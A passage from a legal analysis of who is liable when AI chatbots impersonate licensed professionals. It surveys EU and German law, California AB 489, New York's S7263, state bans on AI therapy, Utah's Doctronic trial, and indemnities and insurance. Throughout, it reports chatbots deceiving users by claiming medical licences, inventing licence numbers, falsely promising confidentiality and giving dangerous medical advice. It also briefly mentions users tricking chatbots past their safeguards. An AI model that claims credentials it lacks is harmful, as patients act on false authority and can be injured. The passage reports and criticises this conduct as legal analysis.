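A website would compare Dr Lee to that column. The comparison is imperfect because the newspaper only printed what somebody had written, whereas the chatbot wrote its answer to the woman's own question. As in Garcia's case, the woman would do better to argue that the design does not offer the safety that people are entitled to expect.

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of private data. A health insurer that paid the woman's bills can take over her claim if national law allows it. A doctor whose reputation has suffered cannot use the directive, nor can a publisher that paid for invented articles.

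Professionals copied by an AI persona might have benefited from the AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the European Commission proposed in September 2022. It would have helped people who sue under ordinary national fault rules, without creating a new kind of liability. If a claimant proved that the defendant broke a relevant duty of care, and that this had probably influenced the AI's output, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the output. For systems that the AI Act does not classify as high-risk, which would include most chatbots, the presumption would have applied only where the judge found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it has since done so. A copied doctor must therefore prove fault and causation under her country's existing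 rules.

### The crime of using a false title

Several European countries make it a crime to claim a professional title without authority. Germany's offence, under section 132a of its Criminal Code, carries up to a year in prison. It covers titles including doctor, psychotherapist, pharmacist and lawyer, as well as academic degrees and titles similar enough to cause confusion. The Federal Court of Justice has said the law is meant to protect members of the public who might trust a title and take harmful steps as a result. As with Pennsylvania's ban on holding out, the prosecutor need not prove that anyone was hurt.

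Section 132a punishes a person who intentionally uses a title without authority. A man who answered patients' messages himself as "Dr Lee, cardiologist" would be a simple case. The case is harder when software answers, because the man who wrote the character gave the title to a fictional figure and could say that he never claimed to be a doctor himself. The website's managers never used the title. German law does not punish companies criminally, but it allows an administrative fine against a company when one of its managers commits an offence.

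For most offences in German law, a person acts intentionally if they recognise that the offence might occur and accept that possibility, even if they don't want it to happen. A manager who had read complaints about chatbots posing as doctors and left them online would therefore be at some risk of conviction, if a court accepted that running the chatbot amounts to using the title. I doubt that many prosecutors would choose a chatbot as their test case, because human impostors are much easier to convict. If the website were run from abroad, there would also be a dispute over whether German law applies.

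A regulator or a competitor who only wants the title removed can use Germany's law on unfair competition. It lets competitors and consumer associations ask a civil court to stop misleading claims about qualifications, without having to prove a crime. Neither that court nor a prosecutor could do much about the title "journalist", which section 132a does not protect.

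## American statutes written for chatbots that pose as professionals

Germany's law on false titles does not clearly cover a company whose chatbot claims a title. In California, Assembly Bill 489 (AB 489), in force since January 2026, explicitly lets licensing boards act against companies whose AI uses terms that imply a health licence. New York legislators have been working on a broader bill, S7263, which also covers lawyers, and several other states have passed narrower laws on AI therapists.

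Anyone drafting such a law has to decide who is liable, what conduct to forbid, who may enforce the ban, what the penalty is, and whether a company can defend itself by telling users that they are talking to AI. Senators changed S7263 to a quite different set of answers when they rewrote it in May 2026.

| | California's AB 489 | S7263 as introduced | S7263 as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Anyone who develops or deploys the AI | Anyone who owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, except a company that only licenses out the technology | The same |
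| Forbidden conduct | Using terms that imply a health licence | Giving advice that would be unlicensed practice if it came from a person | Knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional |
| Who may enforce | Health licensing boards | Anyone who suffers damage | The attorney general |
| Penalty | Court orders and the existing penalties for false titles, with each use counted separately | Actual damages, plus legal costs if the violation was wilful | Up to $15,000 a day, and court orders |
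| Is an AI notice a defence? | The law does not address this | No | No |

### California's ban on implied health licences

California already made it a crime to claim a health profession's title without a licence. Nixon Peabody's *Proposed California law seeks to curb AI tools impersonating health care providers* (2025) cites section 2054 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which covers terms implying that someone is a physician. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) noted that the existing rules explicitly covered only individuals and corporations misrepresented as medical providers. A company could have argued that it never called itself a doctor, and that its chatbot was neither an individual nor a corporation.

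California's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) closes this gap by making the existing rules on health titles enforceable against anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses the forbidden terms in its "advertising or functionality". It also bans any term implying that a licensed human is providing the AI's advice or care.

"Functionality" is probably the most useful word in AB 489, because it should cover what a chatbot tells a user in conversation. If Emilie, the chatbot psychiatrist in Pennsylvania's lawsuit, had claimed a California licence, the state's Medical Board would not need to explain how a company can hold itself out as a doctor through a character. It could rely on the facts that Character Technologies develops and deploys the system and that the system used the term. AB 489 does not itself require the company to have known about the claim, although a court might read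 some intent requirement into the older title rules because they are criminal.

The word "develops" could also cover the company that supplied the model for Dr Lee, the invented cardiologist. If the model calls itself a cardiologist whenever a customer asks it to, its maker has arguably developed a system that uses the title. The maker would reply that the relevant system is the website's chat service, which somebody else built. The text does not settle this, but a supplier faces more legal risk here than under New York's bill.

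The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) describes the bill as one that "clarifies" the reach of the title rules. Other states could use that wording if a chatbot company cites AB 489, as it might cite Delaware's new law, to argue that older statutes do not cover software. They could answer that California's legislators thought they were only making the law clearer.

Each health profession's board enforces AB 489 for its own titles and can ask a court to order a company to stop. Each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation. Users interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times, and if a character that popular claimed a California licence in one of every hundred interactions, the company would have committed about 455 violations. AB 489 sets no fine of its own, so the penalty for each violation would depend on the older title rules.

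California's AB 489 does not give a deceived patient the right to sue. She might be able to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, as Jonathan Faridian did against DoNotPay, but she would probably recover only a subscription fee. To recover a hospital bill, she could sue for negligence and cite the AB 489 violation as evidence. In its suit against OpenAI, Sam Nelson's family cites a California provision that appears to be AB 489.

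No board appears to have brought a case under AB 489 by early December 2026. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) lists plans for a newsletter article and, if needed, work with the Department of Consumer Affairs on an enforcement code. These are modest preparations, and a board that mostly disciplines doctors may have little experience investigating software companies. The lack of cases seems unlikely to reflect a lack of violations, since Spotlight PA found false licence numbers on five services in a handful of test conversations.

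The law leaves open whether disclosing that a chatbot is an AI helps the company. The ban on implying that a licensed human is giving the advice would be hard to apply to a chatbot that plainly calls itself software. The older title rules apply whether or not users think a human is present, so disclosure should be less useful as a defence. If a character says it is an AI and then gives a licence number, a board would therefore do better to rely on the title rules.

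### New York's bill before and after its amendment

Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced S7263 in April 2025. The original text, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2025), made a chatbot's "proprietor" liable and barred it from letting the chatbot give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would break a licensing law if a person gave it. The bill covered lawyers and 13 groups of professions licensed under the state's Education Law, including doctors, nurses, vets, engineers and architects.

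Had it become law, the bill would have applied even if the chatbot never claimed to hold a licence. A New Yorker in the position of Scott Winters, the pastor whose suit alleges that ChatGPT misdiagnosed him, could have sued over the diagnosis alone. Any "person" with actual damages could have sued, not only users, so an insurer in Nippon Life's position might have recovered legal fees from OpenAI.

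The New York State Bar Association's Committee on AI and Emerging Technologies backed this version in January in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), though the committee was not speaking for the whole association. StateScoop reported that a Senate committee then approved the bill 6–0.

Bloomberg Government's commentary objected that legislators had presented the bill as a measure against impersonation, though its text imposed liability even when a chatbot did not falsely claim a credential. For example, a chatbot that told a tenant how to answer her eviction notice might have violated it.

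Gonzalez responded on 6 March 2026 in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, writing that users could still ask questions and receive general information and advice, provided the chatbot did not present itself as a licensed professional. This fairly described what she wanted, but the bill's text contained no such condition. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* summarises the sponsors' stated aim as ensuring that professional advice comes only from licensed humans, which is much closer to the critics' reading.

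New York state senators largely resolved the dispute on 26 May by amending the bill. Under the new text, an "operator" may not "knowingly permit" its chatbot to impersonate "an actual or fictitious practitioner" in a way that would break the licensing laws if a person did it. The bill would still cover Emilie, as well as a chatbot that used a real cardiologist's name, but not Winters's conversations, because ChatGPT never told him it was a doctor.

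The amendment also removed the private right to sue, so only the attorney general could bring a case under the bill. Gonzalez had written in March that people should be able to seek damages from a company whose chatbot posed as a professional and gave them bad advice. The bill's title still refers to "liability for damages caused by a chatbot".

The attorney general would have to prove that the operator knowingly permitted the impersonation. The bill treats every operator as knowing that a chatbot cannot lawfully practise a profession, so a company could not claim that it thought its software was entitled to a licence, but it does not treat the operator as knowing that a particular character is posing as a doctor. A company that hosts millions of characters would say that it had never heard of Dr Lee. The attorney general would probably answer that a company permits impersonation knowingly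 if it has read repeated reports of it and changed nothing. The bill would also require the attorney general to run a website for complaints, and forwarding a complaint to the operator would remove any doubt that it knew about that character.

An exemption protects the operator when the impersonation is "a result of a user intentionally circumventing the terms of service" or the safeguards. This makes sense when the person complaining is the one who tricked the chatbot into calling itself a doctor, but the exemption is not limited to that case. Suppose the website's terms forbid characters with medical titles, and a man creates a character called Dr Lee anyway. The website could argue that he circumvented its terms, and escape liability to the state for what Dr Lee told a woman who had broken no rule. A court could reply that ignoring a rule nobody enforces is not "circumventing" it. The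 sponsors could prevent this argument by protecting only operators with working safeguards.

Both versions stop an operator from disclaiming liability by telling users that the chatbot is not human. AB 489 has no such rule. But the rule does not cover every disclaimer. Character.AI also tells users to treat what its characters say as fiction, and the company could argue that a character in an acknowledged fiction is not impersonating anyone. That argument would deny that impersonation occurred, rather than try to waive liability for it.

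Both versions also exclude developers that license their chatbot technology to an operator. OpenAI would be an operator when it runs ChatGPT, but not when it sells access to its model to the website that hosts Dr Lee. In the original bill, the exclusion protected suppliers that did not know what their customers were doing. Since May the bill has penalized only knowing conduct, so those suppliers would not be liable anyway, and the exclusion now mainly protects suppliers that do know.

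An operator that leaves a character online for 30 days after learning of it could face a penalty of up to $450,000, which is enough to matter even to a well-funded company.

The amended bill has not become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* shows that it went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, four days after the Assembly's version had reached the stage before a final vote. The New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2025) has the same operative text and 37 named sponsors, so lack of support in that chamber does not explain the delay. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill between June and early December. It belongs to the 2025–2026 session, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January if it does not pass by the end of the year.

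New York did pass a law on chatbots and children. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January (Levy 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The attorney general can seek damages, the shutdown of the chatbot and the destruction of data. The law protects only users under 18, so it does not help an adult who believes Emilie.

### Laws on AI therapists

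States have moved faster to regulate AI in therapy than in any other profession. Nevada and Illinois passed the first of these laws in 2025. According to Mondaq's *Tennessee joins states regulating use of AI in mental health*, Nevada prohibits advertising AI as capable of providing professional mental health care and prohibits chatbots and avatars from providing it. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) describes the Illinois law, in force since August 2025, as the model for much of the later legislation. Colorado and Maine, for example, now let licensed therapists use AI for administrative and support work but not to conduct therapy.

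These laws restrict the services a chatbot provides as well as what it claims to be. A chatbot that conducted psychotherapy could break Nevada's law even if it told users it was an unlicensed machine. By November 2026, seven states had such bans, according to Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026): Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

Tennessee's law is closer to an advertising rule than to a ban on therapy. It forbids anyone who develops or deploys AI from representing to the public that the system "is or is able to act as" a qualified mental health professional. Each violation can cost up to $5,000. According to LexBlog, the law includes a private right of action, so a patient misled by an advertisement for an AI therapist could sue without waiting for a regulator.

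Unlike the FTC's order against DoNotPay, the sentence has no exception for claims that the company can support with evidence. It may be easier to avoid, though, when a user writes a therapist character on a role-play site, because the company can say that it made no representation to the public. Colorado, Georgia and Idaho avoided that difficulty with provisions against chatbots representing themselves as mental health providers.

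Vermont took a simpler approach that does not depend on titles. A company there may not offer mental health services to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of an approved research study. A company would find it hard to avoid this rule by changing "therapist" to "coach" if a court found that it was still offering a mental health service.

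Other states regulate AI therapists less strictly. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that Utah permits mental health chatbots that make the proper disclosures. California's legislature passed SB 903, which would have banned advertising chatbots as therapy (Ibarra, *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026), but signed AB 1979. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* describes AB 1979 as a rule requiring clinics and hospitals to make sure that licensed staff keep their own judgement when software advises them. It does little about chatbots marketed directly to patients, so AB 489 remains the state's main protection against false AI therapists.

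As of late July 2026, no state had enacted a broader ban that year covering chatbots that pose as any kind of licensed health provider, according to Manatt Health. Some legislatures were considering similar rules for nursing and legal services.

### Utah's AI doctor

The laws in California and Tennessee rely on regulators being able to tell when a company is claiming a professional's standing. That is hard to judge with Doctronic, which calls its chatbot an AI doctor but disclaims any licence. Since January 2026, Utah has let the company's software help renew prescriptions.

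Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division will not take action against Doctronic for unlicensed conduct during a 12-month trial, but only when the software renews listed medicines that a licensed professional has already prescribed. The company's other services get no exemption, and anyone the software harms can still sue. Utah has therefore permitted an act normally reserved to doctors without permitting Doctronic to call itself a doctor. California's AB 489, by contrast, restricts the title and leaves the act to other laws.

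The agreement is not a state endorsement, and Doctronic may not mention it in advertising without written approval. Before the software handles a renewal, the company must tell the patient that she is dealing with generative AI, and she must acknowledge the notice. A patient who had read the notice would not think a human doctor was assessing her, but she might still assume that the state had approved the software's medical judgement.

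The agreement protects any Doctronic clinician from discipline by the division if the clinician acts only as the "named prescriber" on a renewal and has no contact with the patient. The pharmacist would then see a licensed person's name on a decision made by software. Unlike Julia Angwin and the doctors copied on TikTok, the clinician agreed to the use of his name, so he has no complaint. But the pharmacist would still take the name to mean that a professional vouches for the prescription, and how far that is true depends on how closely anyone checked it.

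The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported after about three months that a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses to deliberate attacks. These results show that the early arrangement was reasonably safe, but not how the software performs alone.

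On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the programme to be suspended immediately, writing that renewals need clinical judgement and are reserved for licensed practitioners. The board said it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledged a letter signed by 11 of the board's 14 members. The state declined to suspend the programme but promised to consult the board on future health agreements. The dispute was about who may do a doctor's work, and the board's letter did not use the words "AI doctor".

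Doctronic's title, "AI doctor", hardly implies that a licensed human is giving the advice, so it should comply with that part of AB 489. The older title rules are a greater risk because section 2054 names the word "doctor". Doctronic could respond that "AI" removes any suggestion of a licence, as "robot" arguably did in DoNotPay's "robot lawyer". But its proposal to Utah cited its own study, "Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor", which reported that the software's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 cases. The company will have trouble arguing that the title is only a figure of speech because it promotes its software as comparable to doctors.

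Liability under New York's amended bill would depend on whether a chatbot that discloses it is AI can "impersonate" a practitioner. A notice that the chatbot is AI would not excuse an impersonation, but the attorney general would first have to show that there was one, and the title "AI doctor" already discloses that the doctor is AI. Tennessee's wording would easily cover "AI therapist", because the phrase represents that the software can act as a therapist, whether or not anyone mistakes it for a person. Of the three approaches, Tennessee's deals best with borrowed titles, but it also forbids some claims that may turn out to be accurate.

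### Whether Washington can override these laws

Federal law can displace, or pre-empt, state law. Section 230 already does this, so a company accused of violating a state chatbot law could still use it as a defense if a user wrote the chatbot's profile.

A Trump administration executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome, and the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation of such laws by 11 March 2026. Manatt Health reports that the evaluation had still not appeared in late July. A president cannot cancel a state statute by order, so the administration must persuade courts or Congress to act.

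The Justice Department's first case suggests that it is not targeting licensing rules. In April it supported a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. A court halted enforcement, and Colorado replaced the law with a much weaker one in May. The equal-protection argument does not obviously apply to a rule against false medical licences. xAI's own free-speech argument could apply more easily to a ban on advice than to a ban on false credentials, which gave New York's sponsors another good reason to narrow their bill.

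Congress could do more, depending on how it drafted the law. In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft that would block state laws regulating the development of AI models for three years. The draft expressly exempts laws of general applicability and laws on the use of AI. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act is a law of general applicability, since it applies to anyone who claims to be a doctor. The consumer-protection statutes that eight states invoked when they sued OpenAI in October should be exempt for the same reason. S7263 regulates companies that operate chatbots, so it would very likely count as a law on use.

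AB 489 is more open to challenge because it applies to AI developers as well as deployers. A model provider might argue that a rule on what its model may call itself dictates how the company trains the model. California would reply that the law concerns what the finished system tells patients. Even if the provider won, the state could still enforce AB 489 against the website that presented Dr Lee to patients. The White House's recommendation to spare developers would also leave the website open to enforcement.

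Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn has circulated a different draft that would pre-empt state AI laws while creating a federal duty of care for developers and a right for injured people to sue. Its effect on AB 489 and the therapy bans would depend on its exceptions. Unless Congress wrote something unusually broad, a company would have only a weak argument that enforcing an old medical statute against a chatbot turns the statute into an AI law, because the statute would still apply to human impostors in the same terms.

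## How companies pass the cost to one another: usage policies, indemnities and insurance

When an injured patient sues, a court decides which companies owe her money, but those companies may not bear the final cost. The companies behind a chatbot have usually signed contracts with each other before anyone is hurt, and those contracts may let a company that loses in court recover what it paid from a customer or supplier.

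The website that hosts Dr Lee, the invented cardiologist, accepted its model provider's business terms and usage policy. The man who wrote the character and the woman who stopped her blood thinner on Dr Lee's advice both accepted the website's terms. The woman has no contract with the model provider.

### What the providers forbid

A usage policy is a provider's list of things customers may not do with its model. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in force from 29 October 2025, banned customers from providing "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Rumours spread that ChatGPT had stopped answering legal and medical questions. PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* describes archived screenshots showing the same restriction in March 2025. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, told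 clients that the tools would work as before and that the revisions were essentially an attempt to limit liability.

The 2025 wording left it unclear whether a tenant who asked ChatGPT about her own eviction was breaking the rule. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without involving a professional. This covers the website behind Dr Lee but not the tenant. The policies also forbid customers to state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials, as Dr Lee's profile does.

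Neither rule restricts OpenAI itself. If the woman had asked ChatGPT directly, OpenAI would have relied on the warning about professional advice in its *Terms of Use* (2026), as it did against Nippon Life. It would also have relied on its *Service terms* (2026), under which its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A plaintiff could fairly ask how that statement fits with ChatGPT Health.

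Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more detailed. It bans misrepresenting professional credentials. It also bans fake personas that convince people they are dealing with a human, but allows clearly disclosed fiction. If a customer's service gives people medical or legal advice about their own cases, a qualified person must review the advice first, and must hold a licence if the law requires one. General information is exempt from this review. The policy's examples of medical advice include "stopping" a medication, which Dr Lee recommended.

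Character.AI puts the duty on its users. Its community guidelines prohibit impersonation and tell users not to give or seek medical, legal or financial advice on the site, according to *Professional Advice Prohibition* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. If Dr Lee's website had the same rule, the woman would have broken it by asking about her tablets. The rule is less persuasive because searching Character.AI for a psychiatrist returns characters presented as psychiatrists.

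### Who reimburses whom

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses from a legal claim. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement requires business customers to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to their applications. If the woman sued OpenAI over a Dr Lee persona that ran on its model, the website would have to pay OpenAI's lawyers and any damages, even if it had followed every rule.

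Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* look narrower. The customer must cover claims related to use that violates the policy or to "Inputs", meaning whatever the customer and its users submit. Dr Lee's description and the woman's question are both inputs, so the difference may be small in practice. But the customer does not have to pay to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement. A website could use that exception if a court found that the model itself violated a law such as California's AB 489.

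The providers promise much less in return. Both indemnify business customers against claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property, but neither promises to cover a patient's injury. OpenAI's indemnity also excludes claims over "trademark or related rights" that arise from using output in trade. A company in the position of Superhuman, which blamed its language models for choosing Julia Angwin's name, would have trouble getting a supplier with that exclusion to pay.

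Both agreements also cap ordinary liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, but exempt indemnities from the cap. If the website paid its provider $30,000 in that period and a fault in the model caused the stroke, the website could recover at most $30,000 from the provider under the contract, while its own indemnity to the provider would have no limit. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small website that clicks "I agree" cannot.

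Companies treat prompters very differently. OpenAI asks only businesses and organisations for an indemnity, but it makes anyone who builds a custom version of ChatGPT "solely responsible", as between OpenAI and the builder, for output based on the builder's instructions. The Character.AI clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Broad User Indemnification Including Death* requires every user to cover the company's losses from claims arising out of their use, including claims over a death.

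On paper, a teenager who invents a doctor on Character.AI must indemnify the company. It seems very unlikely that the company would try to collect, or that a court would help it. The clause also fits poorly with the rest of the contract. According to Terms.Law, users own the characters they create but license them to the company "for any purpose", including promoting the service. Having taken those rights over Emilie, the company would find it harder to argue that she is someone else's responsibility.

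### Terms the patient never accepted

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. The provider's cap and disclaimers protect it against claims by the website, but not against the woman's claim, because she never accepted them. A real cardiologist whose name was used for Dr Lee would be even less restricted, since she would have no contract with anyone involved.

Providers have a way around this. OpenAI's consumer terms extend their liability cap to the company's suppliers. The website could copy that clause, and the model provider would try to limit its liability under terms that the woman did accept.

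Those terms can be severe. Character.AI limits its liability to $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater, according to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability and $100 Cap*. Someone who had paid $9.99 a month for a year could therefore claim only about $120, which would not cover an ambulance ride. Courts do not always enforce such limits. California's Civil Code, for example, voids contracts that excuse a company from its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. A health insurer that takes over the woman's claim generally faces the same defences she would, so it may also have to challenge the cap.

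Arbitration clauses may matter more, because they determine whether a court hears the case. A mother who testified to the US Senate as Doe (2025) said Character.AI told her family that refusing arbitration would mean years of appeals, then declined to take part after they filed for it. This is only her side of the dispute, but it shows how an arbitration clause can delay a claim without defeating it.

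The persona can also contradict the contract. In its complaint to regulators, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) quoted a Character.AI therapist persona promising that "anything you share with me is confidential", although the company could use what people typed for marketing and for training its models. A court deciding what the user agreed to may give little weight to terms that the persona contradicted.

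### Policies as evidence

Plaintiffs can use a usage policy against the company that wrote it. A negligence claim requires a foreseeable danger, and a provider that forbids customers to say its AI holds credentials has foreseen that some will. Nippon Life cites OpenAI's usage policy in its suit over ChatGPT's legal advice.

The provider would reply that writing the rule was the careful thing to do, and a jury might well agree. Much would depend on enforcement. Anthropic has a team that monitors for violations and can limit or end a customer's access, and OpenAI also monitors use. If Dr Lee had been taking questions for a year, the woman's lawyer would ask why the monitoring had not caught it. The provider could answer that a few medical replies are easy to miss among millions of requests. American courts usually treat a company's own rules as evidence and not as the legal standard of care,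 partly because companies would otherwise stop writing them.

The policy hurts the website more, because the website agreed to the ban and then listed a cardiologist persona in its search index. The woman might even argue that the website made its promise to the provider for her benefit, which would let her sue for breach of it. Anthropic's policy, for example, describes its requirements for medical and legal advice as "meant to protect individuals". But her argument would be hard to win, since courts generally want clear proof that the parties meant to give an outsider the right to sue.

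Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes Brenda Leong, a lawyer at the firm ZwillGen, who thinks people bear some responsibility for understanding that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser". That is a fair expectation of someone using a plainly labelled chatbot, but less so of someone whose chatbot has introduced itself as a cardiologist.

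### When one defendant cannot pay

Suppose the woman wins $1,000,000. The jury puts 40% of the fault on the man who wrote the Dr Lee persona, 50% on the website (the deployer) and 10% on the model provider. The man has no money.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The website pays $500,000, the provider pays $100,000, and the woman does not recover the remaining $400,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole sum from any defendant, who must then seek contributions from the others. The two companies then have to cover the man's share. If they split his share in proportion to their own fault, 50 to 10, the website pays five-sixths of the award and the provider one-sixth.

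| | Author | Deployer | Provider | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | $0 | $500,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Joint liability, author's share redistributed | $0 | $833,333 | $166,667 | $1,000,000 |
| The same, after the deployer indemnifies the provider | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint liability, deployer also insolvent | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

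The indemnity makes no difference to the woman as long as the website can pay. It costs the website $166,667, and the provider pays nothing even though a jury found it partly at fault. If the website fails, the indemnity is nearly worthless, and a provider with 10% of the fault may have to pay everything.

American states differ on which rule applies. Under Pennsylvania's Fair Share Act, a defendant usually owes only its own share unless its fault is at least 60%, so the woman would collect $600,000 there. In an ordinary negligence case in California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each owes only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. If $700,000 of her award were economic, she would collect all of that plus 60% of the other $300,000, or $880,000. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes companies that are liable for the same damage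 jointly and severally liable.

The rule also affects how hard the companies will try to blame the prompter. Suppose the website persuades the jury to move another 10% of the fault from itself to the man. Under several liability, the website saves $100,000 and the patient loses that amount. If the companies must instead cover his share in proportion to their own fault, the website's part falls only from $833,333 to $800,000. Character Technologies' standard reply, that users create the characters, is therefore worth far more in a state with several liability, where the company does not have to cover the share of an anonymous author with no money.

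### Insurers write AI out of their policies

A small website probably could not pay $1,000,000 without insurance. A business would normally claim on its general liability policy, which covers injuries to the public. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, has offered insurers optional clauses that exclude generative AI. The broadest clause removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation when they arise out of generative AI. If the website's insurer has added that clause, the policy does not cover the stroke.

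Other policies may not fill the gap. Technology companies often buy cover for professional errors, but it commonly excludes bodily injury, and a doctor's malpractice insurance does not help a website that employs no doctors. The insurer W. R. Berkley goes further, with what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of business policy, including professional errors. The exclusion applies to statements made by a chatbot and to failures to detect AI content that someone else produced. The second part might apply to a magazine that printed a Margaux Blanchard article accusing a real person of a crime.

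In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to use AI exclusions in their policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the paper that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by one AI provider's mistake. A model that invents licence numbers will do so on every website that uses it, so it can harm far more people than a single human impostor.

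Because the exclusion is optional, many businesses may still have cover. Some insurers are also selling policies made for AI. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering one, developed by the start-up Armilla, which pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected from Armilla's initial assessment. That would help a company whose chatbot got worse, but it would be less help to the website behind Dr Lee, whose chatbot followed its description from the first day.

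### Two ways to divide the bill

In a 2020 study for the European Parliament, the Italian legal scholar Andrea Bertolini proposed that the victim of an AI accident should have a single, clearly identified party to sue, whichever is best placed to control the risk and insure against it. That party would pay the victim first and then recover from others in the supply chain. In the Dr Lee case, it would most likely be the website. This would spare the woman from proving what happened inside a model she didn't know existed, and leave companies that can afford it to argue over their shares.

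The plan is weakest at the recovery stage. Under the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic offer, the supplier's liability to the website is capped at a year's fees, and the website must indemnify the supplier. The single defendant would in effect be the final payer, and often the party with the least money. Compulsory insurance might solve this, but a legislature would have to impose it at a time when insurers are adding exclusions to their policies.

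Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argues for placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose 2,000 websites would each have to spend $5,000 on a filter that stops characters from claiming medical licences, while the provider could spend $1 million training its model not to claim them. The websites would spend $10 million in total, so by this principle the provider should be liable. But if a character's creator has told it never to admit being an AI, the website that accepted those instructions can probably prevent the harm more cheaply.

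Real costs are much harder to estimate than invented ones. The provider would have to count the novelists and medical schools whose legitimate use of fictional doctors the training might spoil, and a court would have to estimate all this years later from the parties' own figures. The contract is also a problem, because a provider that a court had picked as the cheapest avoider could recover the damages from the website under its indemnity, and would have little reason to retrain its model. Legislators could prevent that by making the indemnity unenforceable. Many American states already do something similar in construction, voiding clauses that make a subcontractor pay for the main contractor's own negligence. Providers would probably respond by raising prices for all customers, including those that don't use fictional doctors.
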